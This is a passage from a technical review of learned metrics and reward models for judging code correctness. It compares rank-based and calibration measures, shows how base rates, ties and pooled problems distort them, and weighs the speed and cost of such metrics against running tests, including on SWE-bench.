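The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. Here it is 0.551 / 0.562 = 0.98.

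Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a program's two ranks and *n* is the number of programs. Only A and B have swapped places, each by one rank, so the result is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Kendall correlation looks at pairs of programs. A pair is concordant if the tests and the metric put its two programs in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders:

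$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{concordant} + \text{discordant}}$$

Five programs make ten pairs, and only the pair of A and B is discordant, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Kendall's tau is usually closer to zero than Spearman's rho on the same data, so a tau of 0.5 in one paper doesn't necessarily mean weaker agreement than a rho of 0.6 in another.

AUC needs a yes-or-no label for each program. Only A passes every test, so A is labeled correct and the other four incorrect. The metric scores A above C, D and E but below B, which gives an AUC of 3/4 = 0.75. A tie between a correct and an incorrect program would count as half. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

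Best-of-N accuracy depends only on the program with the highest score. Here that is B, which fails a test, so this problem counts as a failure even though all the correlations are high. Swapping A and B changes the correlations very little, because it affects only one pair in ten and B is nearly correct. But their order determines whether someone who uses the top-ranked program gets one that passes every test.

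Calibration error checks the values of the scores, whereas the rank-based measures check only their order. It treats each score as a predicted probability that the program is correct. Researchers group the programs into bins by score, often ten of them, and compare each bin's average score with the share of its programs that are correct:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_m - \text{average score}_m\bigr|$$

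Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of programs in bin *m*. Suppose 60 of 100 programs score about 0.9 and 45 of those are correct, while the other 40 score about 0.2 and 4 of those are correct. The score differs from the fraction correct by about 0.15 in the first bin and 0.10 in the second, so the calibration error is about 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

A metric can order programs well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score would leave all the correlations and the AUC unchanged, but would usually ruin the calibration. Zhu and colleagues call CodeScaler's scores "well-calibrated", but their evidence is that correct programs tend to score higher than incorrect ones. The scores aren't probabilities, and converting them with the function σ from the pairwise loss would give a program that scores 3.77, the average for incorrect programs, a 98% chance of being correct. *Code-MUE*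 (2026), which measures how uncertain a model is about the code it writes, similarly calls its measure "highly calibrated" because it correlates strongly with correctness.

### Matching the measure to the use

The three uses of a metric call for different measures:

| Use | Most relevant measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one program | Best-of-N accuracy | Only the top-ranked program counts |
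| Rewarding a model in training | AUC within each problem, and calibration error | Every program's score affects the training |
| Comparing models | Pearson or Spearman correlation between models' average scores and their pass rates | Errors on individual programs can average out |

Spearman and Kendall correlations with pass ratios are also relevant to training when the reward is meant to give partial credit.

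Best-of-N accuracy is easy to misread without the model's pass@1 and pass@N. Choosing a sample at random would match pass@1, and a perfect scorer would match pass@N. For Codex-S on HumanEval, choosing by average token probability closed only 17% of the gap between the two.

Shum and colleagues found that as the number of candidates grew, reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes made worse choices, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally made better ones. They attribute the worse choices to the additional unusual attempts in a larger set of candidates, since a single incorrect attempt with an inflated score is enough to cause a wrong choice.

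Two small reward models provide evidence that one measure isn't enough. They were almost equally good at picking attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of about one task in 500. But they performed very differently as training rewards, and the second made training collapse. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and the second model's calibration error was three times the first's.

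Shum and colleagues plotted the scores for eight randomly chosen tasks, with 32 attempts at each. The first model consistently gave high scores to successful attempts and low scores to failures. The second model's scores for the two groups overlapped, so no cutoff would have separated them. Best-of-N accuracy may not show this difference because it uses only one attempt per task, whereas AUC compares all the attempts. Best-of-N accuracy is also imprecise, because a solve rate near 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two percentage points.

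Verifiers with nearly the same AUC can also differ in how well they pick solutions. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a verifier from an earlier project, SWE-Gym, had an AUC of 0.776, and the finished SWE-RM had 0.783. But the attempts picked by the SWE-Gym verifier solved 51.2% of the tasks, slightly below the 51.6% for a single attempt, while SWE-RM's picks solved 62.0%.

One likely reason is that the SWE-Gym verifier can read only 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues gave their own model the same limit, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and its best-of-32 accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 74.4% at a limit of 256,000 tokens. Because an attempt that is too long to score can't be chosen, an evaluation should also report the share of programs that the metric could score.

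AUC is useful when a metric's scores serve as training rewards, because each attempt's score determines how strongly the model learns to repeat it. Among pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt, 1 − AUC is the share in which the incorrect attempt gets the larger reward.

The argument for calibration is weaker. Shum and colleagues reason that training on a perfectly calibrated score would change the model in the same way, on average, as training on the true labels. That isn't true in general, because calibration helps only if the scores also separate correct attempts from incorrect ones. For example, if half of all attempts succeed, a reward model that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but training on its scores wouldn't teach the model to favor one attempt over another.

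*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared several reliability measures for code models. Calibration error could fall sharply without making it easier to decide which predictions to accept and which to send for review. Calibration error also depends on how the scores fall into bins, and different measures could rank the same model differently.

### When correct programs are rare

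Suppose a metric accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones. Whether you can trust the programs it accepts depends on how many were correct to begin with. For 1,000 programs:

| Share of programs that are correct | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |

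The metric distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones equally well in every row, with an overall accuracy of 90%. But when only 10% of programs are correct, half of the programs it accepts are incorrect, and rejecting every program would be just as accurate.

A judge evaluated on a balanced set of programs can be less reliable at identifying correct programs when most programs are incorrect. Ugare and Chandra's judge, for example, agreed with the tests on 93% of patches when half the patches were correct. If it made mistakes at the same rate on correct and incorrect patches, and only 10% of patches were correct, about 40% of the patches it accepted would be wrong.

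AUC has the same limitation. It compares one correct program with one incorrect program at a time, so it doesn't depend on how common each kind is. Anyone using a metric as a filter should therefore also estimate the share of correct programs in their own setting.

AUC depends on which incorrect programs are in the sample. CodeScaler's AUC was 0.990 on the test set with mismatched solutions, but 0.879 on attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base.

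### Ties and mixed problems

Many programs get exactly the same test result, especially when the label is simply pass or fail. The Kendall formula above, which both Dong and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues give, leaves out tied pairs. Zhou and colleagues used pass-or-fail labels and compared only programs written for the same problem. The pairs that remain each contain one correct and one incorrect program, and if no scores are tied,

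$$\tau = 2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$$

In the five-program example, using pass-or-fail labels leaves four pairs. Three are in the right order and one in the wrong order, so Kendall's tau is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, which equals 2 × 0.75 − 1.

Zhou and colleagues reported Kendall correlations for CodeBERTScore on HumanEval of 0.553 in Java, 0.422 in Python, 0.327 in C++ and 0.319 in JavaScript. These correlations correspond to AUCs of about 0.78, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.66. In JavaScript, then, CodeBERTScore scored a correct program higher than an incorrect one about two-thirds of the time.

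Leaving out ties inflates the measured agreement of a metric that gives only a few different scores. When Qwen3-32B scored CodeJudgeBench programs from 1 to 5, about half the pairs tied. Ignoring those ties gives a Kendall correlation of 0.55, while counting each as half right gives the equivalent of 0.28.

Some metrics produce far more ties than others. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, compared the scores that different models' programs received on the same problem. CodeBERTScore gave tied scores in about 3% of comparisons, while CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU that ignores very common runs of tokens, did so in 48%.

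Spearman keeps the ties and gives tied programs their average rank. With pass-or-fail labels, this stops even a perfect metric from reaching 1. In a large set with no tied scores, if a share *p* of the programs is correct, the highest possible value is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

If a metric gives every program a different score, its highest possible Spearman correlation with pass/fail results is 0.87 when half the programs are correct, 0.52 when 10% are and 0.17 when 1% are. A Spearman of 0.5 could therefore be mediocre on one benchmark and almost perfect on another. *Code-MUE* reports both Spearman and AUC for its four datasets and eight models. This is good practice because a perfect metric has an AUC of 1 regardless of how many programs are correct.

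A more serious problem arises when researchers pool programs from different problems. Suppose a metric recognizes whether a problem is easy but can't judge the programs at all:

| Problem | Correct programs | Incorrect programs | Score given to every program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |

Pooling the 20 programs gives 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. The metric orders 64 pairs correctly and 4 incorrectly, and ties on 32, for an AUC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Its calibration error is zero, since 80% of the programs that score 0.8 are correct and 20% of those that score 0.2 are. But within each problem its AUC is 0.5, and picking a program by its score is the same as picking at random.

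Shum and colleagues calculated AUC and calibration error over 16,000 pooled attempts at 500 tasks, so their figures mix a verifier's ability to identify easy tasks with its ability to identify good attempts. This may be another reason why the SWE-Gym verifier had a respectable AUC but picked attempts so badly. To judge a metric for picking or training, researchers should calculate AUC within each task and average the results. They must leave out tasks where every attempt passes or every attempt fails, because these have no pairs of passing and failing attempts to compare.

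### What CodeScore's 0.704 measures

The strongest correlation reported for CodeScore comes from APPS-Eval, the dataset that Dong and colleagues built from APPS. They compared several metrics with pass ratios on an average of 181 tests per problem:

| Method | Spearman correlation with the pass ratio |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.116 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.153 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.180 |
| Original APPS tests, about 13 per problem | 0.411 |
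| CodeScore, given the description and a reference solution | 0.704 |

CodeScore agrees with test results far more closely than the text-based metrics do. Its Pearson correlation with those results is 0.721, and its Kendall correlation is 0.528. Its predicted pass ratios are off by 0.104 on average. Scoring every program 0 would give an average error of 0.179, which is the average pass ratio in the test set.

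But only about 37 of the 33,395 test programs (0.11%) pass every test. If CodeScore had ranked all 37 last, its Spearman correlation would have fallen by only about 0.01. The 0.704 correlation is therefore good evidence that CodeScore can predict what share of the tests a faulty program passes, but almost no evidence that it can identify a correct program.

The "true" pass ratios can also be wrong. The expected answers for the generated inputs came from running a known solution, so a program passes if it agrees with that solution. Errors can arise if the solution has a bug, the problem allows several valid answers, or a generated input breaks a rule in the problem description. APPS-Eval has about 13 reference solutions per problem, so running several of them on each new input would expose many of these cases.

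Surprisingly, CodeScore agreed with the pass ratios better than the original tests did. Dong and colleagues conclude that a small number of tests is insufficient. This partly explains the result, because programs that score differently on the larger suite can tie on the smaller one.

The number of tests can't fully explain the 0.411, though. The average pass ratio was 0.098 on the original tests and 0.179 on the extended suites. If the new tests were more of the same kind, the two averages should be about equal. The generated inputs seem to be easier, so the 0.411 partly reflects a difference between two kinds of test. CodeScore also had an advantage in predicting the labels because it had learned from others produced by the same procedure. The result doesn't show that a learned metric is better than real tests at recognizing correct programs.

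Measuring how well tests rank programs is still useful, and it puts execution-based and learned metrics on the same scale. *ACES* (2026) does this with AUC, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. If only one program in a pair passes a test, the test counts as a vote for that program. If both pass or both fail, the test doesn't affect their order. The AUC is the share of pairs that the combined votes put in the right order. Counting passes gives a misleading test as much weight as an informative one, which lowers the AUC.

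### Similar text and correct behaviour

Naik tested how well CodeBERTScore measures correctness, using programs that ten models wrote for 421 problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The Pearson correlation between the score and whether a program passed all the tests was only 0.162. Squaring it shows that the score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in correctness.

Naik also compared CodeBERTScore with "editing effort", a measure of the work a programmer would need to turn the program into the reference solution, based on the number of single-character changes required. The Kendall correlation was 0.72 and the Spearman 0.89. The paper suggests that CodeBERTScore could be useful for estimating this effort, but Naik did not time programmers or watch them edit. Because the measure is based on character changes, the strong correlation mainly shows that CodeBERTScore follows the similarity of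 the text. The plain character count agreed slightly better with the test results than CodeBERTScore did, at 0.186.

Zhou and colleagues had found a higher correlation with correctness on Python (Spearman 0.415), but the two studies used different measures and different programs. Zhou and colleagues scored programs from one model, Codex, and chose settings for each language, such as which network layer to take the vectors from. Naik combined programs from ten models, including GPT-4, so differences in style between models could have affected the scores.

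The raw scores are also hard to interpret, since a score of 0.8 is only weak evidence of whether a program works. Zhou and colleagues found that even unrelated Java programs had an average similarity of 0.78. Naik found an average score of 0.79 for real attempts at Python problems.

### Agreement for programs and for models

CodeBERTScore looks much better when the task is to rank models. Naik lists each model's average score and the share of problems it solved. The Spearman correlation calculated from those figures is 0.90 on HumanEval and 0.82 on MBPP.

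A metric can rank models well even if it ranks individual programs badly, because averaging over hundreds of programs removes much of the random error. The ten models were also easier to rank than models of similar ability would be, because their solve rates on HumanEval ranged from 1.8% to 66.5%. With only ten models, the correlations are imprecise.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one model. On HumanEval, StarChat2-15B solved 36.6% of the problems but had the lowest CodeBERTScore, 0.500, while CodeLLaMA-13B solved 1.8% and scored 0.705. On MBPP, CodeQwen1.5-7B had a higher CodeBERTScore than GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.857 to 0.844), although it solved fewer problems (61.9% to 78.6%).

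A high correlation with test results across models does not show that a metric can reliably pick individual programs. Good agreement on individual programs also does not guarantee a fair comparison of models, because small errors can all favour the same model. Researchers need to measure agreement at the level where they will use the scores, whether that is individual programs or whole models.

### Results on familiar problems

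*MATCH*, which compares vectors for the description and the program, reported some of the highest correlations with correctness in 2025. These are its results on HumanEval for the version with frozen encoders and a linear layer, next to its own measurements for CodeBERTScore:

| Language | Spearman, CodeBERTScore | Spearman, MATCH | Kendall, CodeBERTScore | Kendall, MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.403 | 0.701 | 0.547 | 0.673 |
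| Python | 0.418 | 0.701 | 0.464 | 0.668 |
| JavaScript | 0.389 | 0.630 | 0.331 | 0.439 |
| C++ | 0.390 | 0.688 | 0.331 | 0.494 |

MATCH is better in every comparison, but unlike CodeBERTScore, it was trained on HumanEval test results. *MATCH* describes random splits of the dataset into training and test programs. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so unless the researchers kept all the programs for a problem together, the model would have seen test results for the same problems during training. It could then have learned which problems Codex usually solves, which would raise a pooled correlation without helping to choose between two attempts at the same problem.

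The figures fit that explanation. MATCH's lead is larger on Spearman than on Kendall in all four languages. *MATCH* reports figures for CodeBERTScore similar to those of Zhou and colleagues, which suggests that it also calculated Kendall only within problems. If so, knowing a problem's difficulty would help with Spearman but not with Kendall. This doesn't prove that the problems overlapped, because the two measures also treat ties differently.

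The Kendall results are less decisive in other ways too. ICE-Score, with GPT-4o as the judge, did better than MATCH in JavaScript (0.540) and C++ (0.509). MATCH's JavaScript result also varied a lot across the five random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.107.

*MATCH* also compares MATCH with CodeScore after training both on the same data. On MBPP-Eval, which Dong and colleagues built from MBPP, the Spearman correlation with pass ratios was 0.516 for MATCH and 0.488 for CodeScore when neither received a reference solution. This small lead is a better guide to the difference between trained metrics than the large gaps on HumanEval.

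CodeScaler's AUC of 0.879 could also be lower on new problems. Zhu and colleagues measured it on attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base at problems from DeepCoder, the same model and dataset that supplied the reward model's training pairs. The result shows that CodeScaler learned to separate correct from incorrect programs on that material.

In the same groups of attempts, the program that CodeScaler ranked first was correct 79.8% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of the programs were correct, because if 70% were, a random pick would be correct 70% of the time. On the four benchmarks used to compare strict and loose labels, CodeScaler's choice among eight programs was correct only about 43% of the time. The problems and programs were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reward model's judgement deteriorated, but it does show that a best-of-N figure from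 one set of programs is a poor guide to results on another.

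## Measuring speed and cost

Learned metrics make mistakes that running the tests would not, so where tests already exist, the main reason to use a learned metric is to save time or money. Published savings range from about 10% of the running time to "three orders of magnitude". Much of that spread comes from researchers counting different things.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Speed can mean throughput (the number of programs scored per second on stated hardware) or latency (the time one user waits for an answer). Someone training a model on millions of programs cares mostly about throughput, while a programmer waiting for a coding assistant cares about latency. Extra machines reduce latency only if they can share the work.

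Predictors usually run on graphics cards and tests on ordinary processor cores, so a fair comparison uses hardware of equal price. Orlanski and colleagues report that in January 2026 Amazon's cloud charged $3.00 an hour for a graphics card with 48 GB of memory and $3.07 for 64 cores with 256 GB. At those prices, a fair comparison matches a predictor on one card with a test suite running on about 64 cores. Google charged $5.78 for the card and $3.11 for the cores, which raises the equivalent number of cores to about 120.

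Both sides of the comparison also have to use their hardware well. A graphics card works fastest on many programs at once, but a batch with a fixed number of programs wastes memory when one program is much longer than the rest. Orlanski and colleagues instead added programs until a batch reached a set number of tokens, 200,000 for their larger reward model. The equivalent for tests is to keep every core busy, since running one test at a time on a 64-core machine leaves 63 cores idle.

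Evaluation time depends just as much on the amount of testing. A suite of 200 tests takes far longer than a suite of 10, but a harness that reports only pass or fail can stop at the first failure. Time limits also matter, because a program in an endless loop occupies a core until it reaches the limit.

Execution-based metrics also require someone to write tests and often build an environment, while a predictor needs labelled programs and training. Most comparisons leave out this preparation because they use a benchmark that supplies the tests and a predictor that is already trained.

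### When a predictor repays its training

Let *L* be the cost of running tests to label the training programs and *T* the cost of training. If testing a program costs *c*<sub>test</sub> and predicting its result costs *c*<sub>pred</sub>, the savings cover the preparation after

$$n^{*} = \frac{L + T}{c_{\text{test}} - c_{\text{pred}}}$$

programs. If predicting costs more than testing, the predictor never repays its training.

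If each new problem needs its own tests or environment, which cost *S* to set up, and a model writes *k* programs per problem, the average cost of testing a program is *c*<sub>test</sub> + *S*/*k*. Predictors therefore compare most favorably with testing when setup is expensive and each problem has few candidate programs.

If the labels come from test suites like the ones the predictor will replace, *L* is roughly the number of training programs times *c*<sub>test</sub>. The break-even point then can't be lower than the number of training programs, even if training and prediction cost nothing. For CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues avoided this by reusing programs that another model wrote, and the harness tested, during that model's own training. If that model was going to be trained anyway, the labels add almost no cost.

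### CodeScore's "three orders of magnitude"

Dong and colleagues conclude that CodeScore is three orders of magnitude faster than running tests. They report each time as a multiple of how long BLEU takes on the same programs. On the 33,395 test programs of APPS-Eval, BLEU took 26.0 seconds. CodeScore took 44.2 times as long when it read both the description and a reference solution, and running 181 tests per problem took 20,700 times as long. Converting their multiples into ordinary units gives:

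| Dataset and tests per problem | Running the tests | CodeScore | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS-Eval, 181 tests | 150 hours | 19 minutes | 470 |
| APPS-Eval, original 13 tests | 11 hours | 19 minutes | 34 |
| MBPP-Eval, 102 tests | 6.9 hours | 18 seconds | 1,390 |
| HE-Eval, 108 tests | 11.8 hours | 64 seconds | 660 |

CodeScore's speed advantage over running the tests reaches a factor of a thousand only on MBPP-Eval. The figure of 20,700 for APPS-Eval compares the tests with BLEU, not CodeScore. The advantage also depends on the size of the test suite. In the second row, Dong and colleagues had multiplied the number of tests by 14, which multiplied CodeScore's advantage by 14.

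The tests almost certainly ran one at a time, though Dong and colleagues don't state how many cores they used. Dividing the total time by the number of test runs gives 0.08 to 0.11 seconds per run across the three datasets, and about 0.09 on APPS-Eval. That is about how long Python takes to start, run a small program and exit.

Spread evenly over 64 cores, the 150 hours of work would take about 2 hours 20 minutes. CodeScore, at 19 minutes, would then be about seven times as fast, which is still useful but far less than 470 times. This comparison assumes that CodeScore's graphics card costs about as much as the 64 cores.

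Stopping at the first failure could eliminate the advantage. Almost none of the programs pass every test, and the average program fails 82% of its tests, so most would fail very early. Even at an average of ten tests per program, 64 cores would finish in about eight minutes. The sevenfold figure still applies to anyone who needs pass ratios, which require running the whole suite.

CodeScore also needs labelled training data. Its training set is eight times the size of the test set, so labelling it at the same pace would take about 1,200 hours on one core. Using the ratio of seven, CodeScore would have to score about 310,000 new programs to save as much time as the labelling took, not counting training time. The APPS-Eval test set contains about a ninth of that number.

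### Tests and reward models at equal prices

Orlanski and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. In the February 2026 version of *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, they trained reward models with 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. They then used Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B to generate 128 programs for each test problem and calculated best-of-64 accuracy from these programs.

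The reward models ran on one A6000 GPU and the tests on 64 cores. The timings include preparing the programs and processing the results, but not reading from disk. Results are averaged over six separately trained copies of each reward model.

| Method on CodeContests | Programs per second | Best-of-64 accuracy | Cost per 100,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test suite | 2.95 | 20.69% | $28 |
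| Reward model, 1.5 billion parameters | 22.53 | 6.34% | $3.70 |
| Reward model, 500 million parameters | 52.49 | 5.33% | $1.60 |
| Ten tests, then the most common program | 120.93 | 17.12% | $0.69 |
| One test, then the most common program | 131.73 | 15.72% | $0.63 |
| Most common program, no tests | 64,778 | 2.55% | under $0.01 |

The paper gives the costs for the methods that use tests, and the other costs are calculated from the paper's speeds and Amazon's prices. At Google's prices, the larger reward model would cost about $7.10.

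One test with a majority vote is faster and more accurate than the larger reward model, and it costs about a sixth as much. The ranking was the same with programs from a stronger generator, Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B, where the reward model reached 12.86% at 23.5 programs per second and one test with voting reached 22.76% at 132.9 programs per second.

Going from one test to ten adds 1.4 percentage points and six cents. The added cost is small because the first ten tests eliminate at least 90% of the candidates, and most of those presumably fail the first test and are never run on the others.

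The reward model looks even worse under the break-even formula. Labelling its CodeContests training problems meant running about 590,000 programs, which would cost about $164 at the full suite's rate. The model saves $24.30 per 100,000 programs compared with the full suite, so it would have to score about 680,000 to recover the labelling cost, and its choices would still be correct less than a third as often as the full suite's. It costs more per program than one test and a vote, so it never breaks even against that method.

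The full suite's speed of 2.95 is probably the least fair number in the table. The full suite allowed programs 30 seconds to run, while the one-test and ten-test checks allowed 3 seconds. It's also unclear whether the full suite stopped at the first failure. The paper describes stopping CodeContests programs at their first error, but it also describes choosing the program that passes the most tests, which requires running every test. A shorter time limit would bring the full suite closer to the reward model's speed, as would stopping at the first failure if the harness didn't already do so.

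The advantage also varies with the benchmark. GSM8K, in the table below, is a set of school maths problems that the model answers with a short program:

| Benchmark | Full suite, programs per second | Reward model (1.5 billion), programs per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 2.95 | 22.53 | 7.6 |
| HumanEval | 22.19 | 64.14 | 2.9 |
| MBPP | 15.01 | 133.17 | 8.9 |
| GSM8K | 88.21 | 113.79 | 1.3 |

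The reward model's speed depends on how much text it processes. A CodeContests description and program average about 1,500 tokens together, compared with about 200 on MBPP. Its throughput works out to between 27,000 and 34,000 tokens per second on all four benchmarks. The speed of testing depends on the number of tests and how long each one runs, so the reward model saves the most time when programs are short and their test suites take long to run. It saves little time on GSM8K, which has a single check per program.

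Orlanski and colleagues used only 32 cores for the tests on the last three benchmarks. If 32 cores cost half as much as 64, checking 100,000 GSM8K programs cost about $0.48 with tests and $0.73 with the reward model, so the tests were cheaper even though they were slower. On MBPP, the reward model cost less than a quarter as much as the extended test suite.

### CodeScaler's tenfold gain

All these comparisons assume that somebody has already supplied the tests. Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with CURE, which, like CodeT, has a model write its own tests and then picks the program that passes the most. ReasonFlux-Coder-7B wrote eight programs for each of 467 CodeForces problems, and for CURE it also wrote eight tests per problem. The measurements used one A100 graphics card:

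| Step | CURE | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 979.3 s | none |
| Running programs on tests | 516.7 s | none |
| Scoring with the reward model | none | 146.1 s |
| Average per problem | 3.20 s | 0.31 s |

CodeScaler is about ten times as fast as CURE when CURE has to write its tests first, and Zhu and colleagues describe the accuracy of the two methods as comparable. Writing the tests takes about two thirds of CURE's time. A language model generates them one token at a time, whereas CodeScaler's reward model reads each program in a single pass. For someone who already has eight tests per problem, using CodeScaler is about 3.5 times as fast as running them.

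The ratio would also fall with more candidates, because the same eight tests are used for all of them. At the measured speeds, choosing among 64 programs would take about 10.9 seconds per problem with CURE and 2.5 seconds with CodeScaler, a ratio of 4.4.

Both totals leave out the time for writing the candidate programs because both methods need them. This doesn't affect the saving of 2.9 seconds per problem, but it inflates the ratio between the totals. If writing eight programs takes as long as writing eight tests, about 2.1 seconds, a user would wait 5.3 seconds with CURE and 2.4 with CodeScaler, making the whole process 2.2 times as fast with CodeScaler.

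### When scoring is a small part of the job

The same arithmetic limits the savings when scores serve as training rewards. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly filling in masked text. They replaced test results as the reward with the score from Pylint, a static checker that looks for likely faults in Python code without running it.

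Scoring code with Pylint instead of running tests reduced the time per rollout, the step in which the model generates and scores its attempts, from 29.3 seconds to 26.5 seconds. Pylint is not a learned metric and takes some time to run, but even an instant scorer could have saved little more, because the model spent most of the rollout writing code.

If scoring takes a share *s* of the total time and a new scorer is *r* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

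$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/r}$$

If running tests takes up 10% of a job's time, replacing them with a scorer that is 470 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.11 times as fast. If tests take up 90%, a scorer that is ten times as fast makes the job 5.3 times as fast. It's worth measuring how long the tests take in the existing process before building a predictor to save time.

Ouyang and colleagues saw a much larger change in accuracy than in speed. DiffuCoder, one of their two models, rose from 53.9% to 67.1% on HumanEval, while the other gained less than two points. On difficult training problems, nearly all of DiffuCoder's programs had failed their tests, so a test-based reward gave it almost nothing to learn from.

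### Containers and test runs for repositories

Evaluating code in repositories, which Orlanski and colleagues left for future work, adds the overhead of containers. A container starts from an image, a stored copy of its environment. The Centre for Software Excellence puts the average image in such evaluations at about 1.4 GB. At that size, the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take up about 700 GB if each image were stored separately.

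Docker images consist of layers, and a machine stores a layer only once even if several images share it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's guide to running SWE-bench Verified, building all the images takes up to several hours and about 280 GB. Epoch AI rearranged the layers and published a set that takes up 30 GiB, a sixfold reduction. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* recommends at least 120 GB of free disk space and 16 GB of memory. Storage is now a modest requirement for a widely used benchmark, since everyone can use the images that one group has optimized, but a company that tests on its own private repository has to do that work itself.

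Starting an environment also takes time. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a system that prepares one in 23.62 seconds on average, about a quarter of the time containers took in the same comparison, which implies about 90 seconds for a container. The paper attributes the gain to skipping most of the isolation that a container sets up and reusing the host machine's own system, so disk speed becomes the main limit.

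The tests themselves can be quick. A sample log in CoreWeave's *Run the SWE-bench LLM benchmark on SUNK using Docker-in-Docker with GPU resources* shows one task evaluated in 56 seconds. Epoch AI ran all of SWE-bench Verified in 62 minutes on one 32-core machine. Because many containers ran in parallel, this averages 7.4 seconds per task, equivalent to about four minutes on a single core.

At half of Amazon's price for 64 cores, the 62 minutes would cost about $1.60, or a third of a cent per task. If the 62 minutes include the time a model took to write the patches, the tests cost even less. Testing can cost far more on other projects. Lin and colleagues note that a comprehensive test suite can take from several minutes to hours. A suite that kept 32 cores busy for an hour would cost about $1.50 per patch.

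### What a many-step judge costs

Ugare and Chandra's judge needs no working environment, but it takes about 38 steps per patch with the template, and each step is another call to a large model. The best available guide to the cost of such a judge is Lin and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, which also read through a repository step by step. They measured the average time per task, in seconds, with and without permission to run code:

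| Agent and tasks | No runs allowed | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 531 | 1,028 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 573 | 1,234 |
| Codex, Lite | 570 | 618 |
| Codex, Verified | 724 | 723 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 585 | 1,033 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 402 | 1,232 |

Banning test runs roughly halved Claude Code's time but hardly affected Codex's. Test runs add time both for the tests themselves and for the agent to process the output and choose its next step.

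The column without test runs matters more for judging. Agents that only read and edit files still take seven to twelve minutes per task. A judge may finish sooner because, unlike these agents, it doesn't have to write a fix, but a judge that works through dozens of steps is unlikely to be faster than a 56-second test run.

It is also likely to cost more. Under the ban, Claude Code read about 50,000 tokens per task and wrote about 16,000. At illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, that comes to about 40 cents, more than a hundred times the third of a cent it costs to run SWE-bench's tests.

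Simulated test runs need fewer steps but can still require many model calls. To choose among eight patches, Sun and colleagues had their model simulate the tests three times for each patch and averaged the verdicts, which takes 24 calls per issue, each with written reasoning. Their method uses servers for large models instead of containers, so it mainly saves the work of building an environment for every repository.

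Which method is cheaper depends on that work. Suppose a judge costs 40 cents per patch and a test run a third of a cent. For a single patch, tests are cheaper only if setting up the environment and writing the tests costs less than about 40 cents, which is rarely possible if an engineer does it. With 32 attempts at the same issue, the limit rises to about $12.70. If the same environment serves hundreds of issues over a year, each with several attempts, even a few days of an engineer's time can pay for itself. A checklist like the one Gerek and colleagues use falls between the two, because all the patches for a task share its one expensive step.

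## Testing transfer to unseen benchmarks

A learned metric is worth training only if it works on programs unlike the ones it was trained on. Researchers call this ability transfer. They test it by leaving some kind of material out of training and then using the metric to score that material, so what they can learn from a test depends on what they left out.

### What to keep out of training

| Kept out of training | What a fall in agreement suggests |
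|---|---|
| Every program for the test problems | The metric had learned which problems are easy |
| A whole benchmark | It depends on the form or length of the tasks, or on the style of their tests |
| Every program by one generating model | It depends on that model's style or typical mistakes |
| A programming language | It depends on syntax or particular libraries |
| Everything published after a certain date | It had been relying on remembered solutions |

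A transfer test should at least hold out whole problems from the metric's training data, since the metric can otherwise score well by memorizing which problems the generator usually solves. For repository benchmarks, it should hold out whole projects, because two issues in one project often involve the same code.

The other splits are easiest to interpret when only one thing changes. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) changed only the programming language in one of their tests. They used the same problems in Python, C++ and Java and divided them the same way for all three, so no problem appeared in training in one language and in testing in another. They also fixed each predictor's settings before applying it to the new material.

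The date split guards against contamination, which can affect a scorer as well as a generator. A scorer that saw a benchmark's solutions in pretraining can recognise them, which hides its weaknesses until it is tested on new or private code. The cutoff date must be later than the newest training data of both the scorer and the model that wrote the programs.

A transfer result means little without other methods' results on the same programs. A trivial baseline, such as picking at random or taking the most common program, shows whether the metric adds anything. A handful of real tests shows what a user could get for very little computation. Retraining the metric on the new benchmark shows how much of a fall comes from harder material. When the metric picks programs, researchers can also report how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

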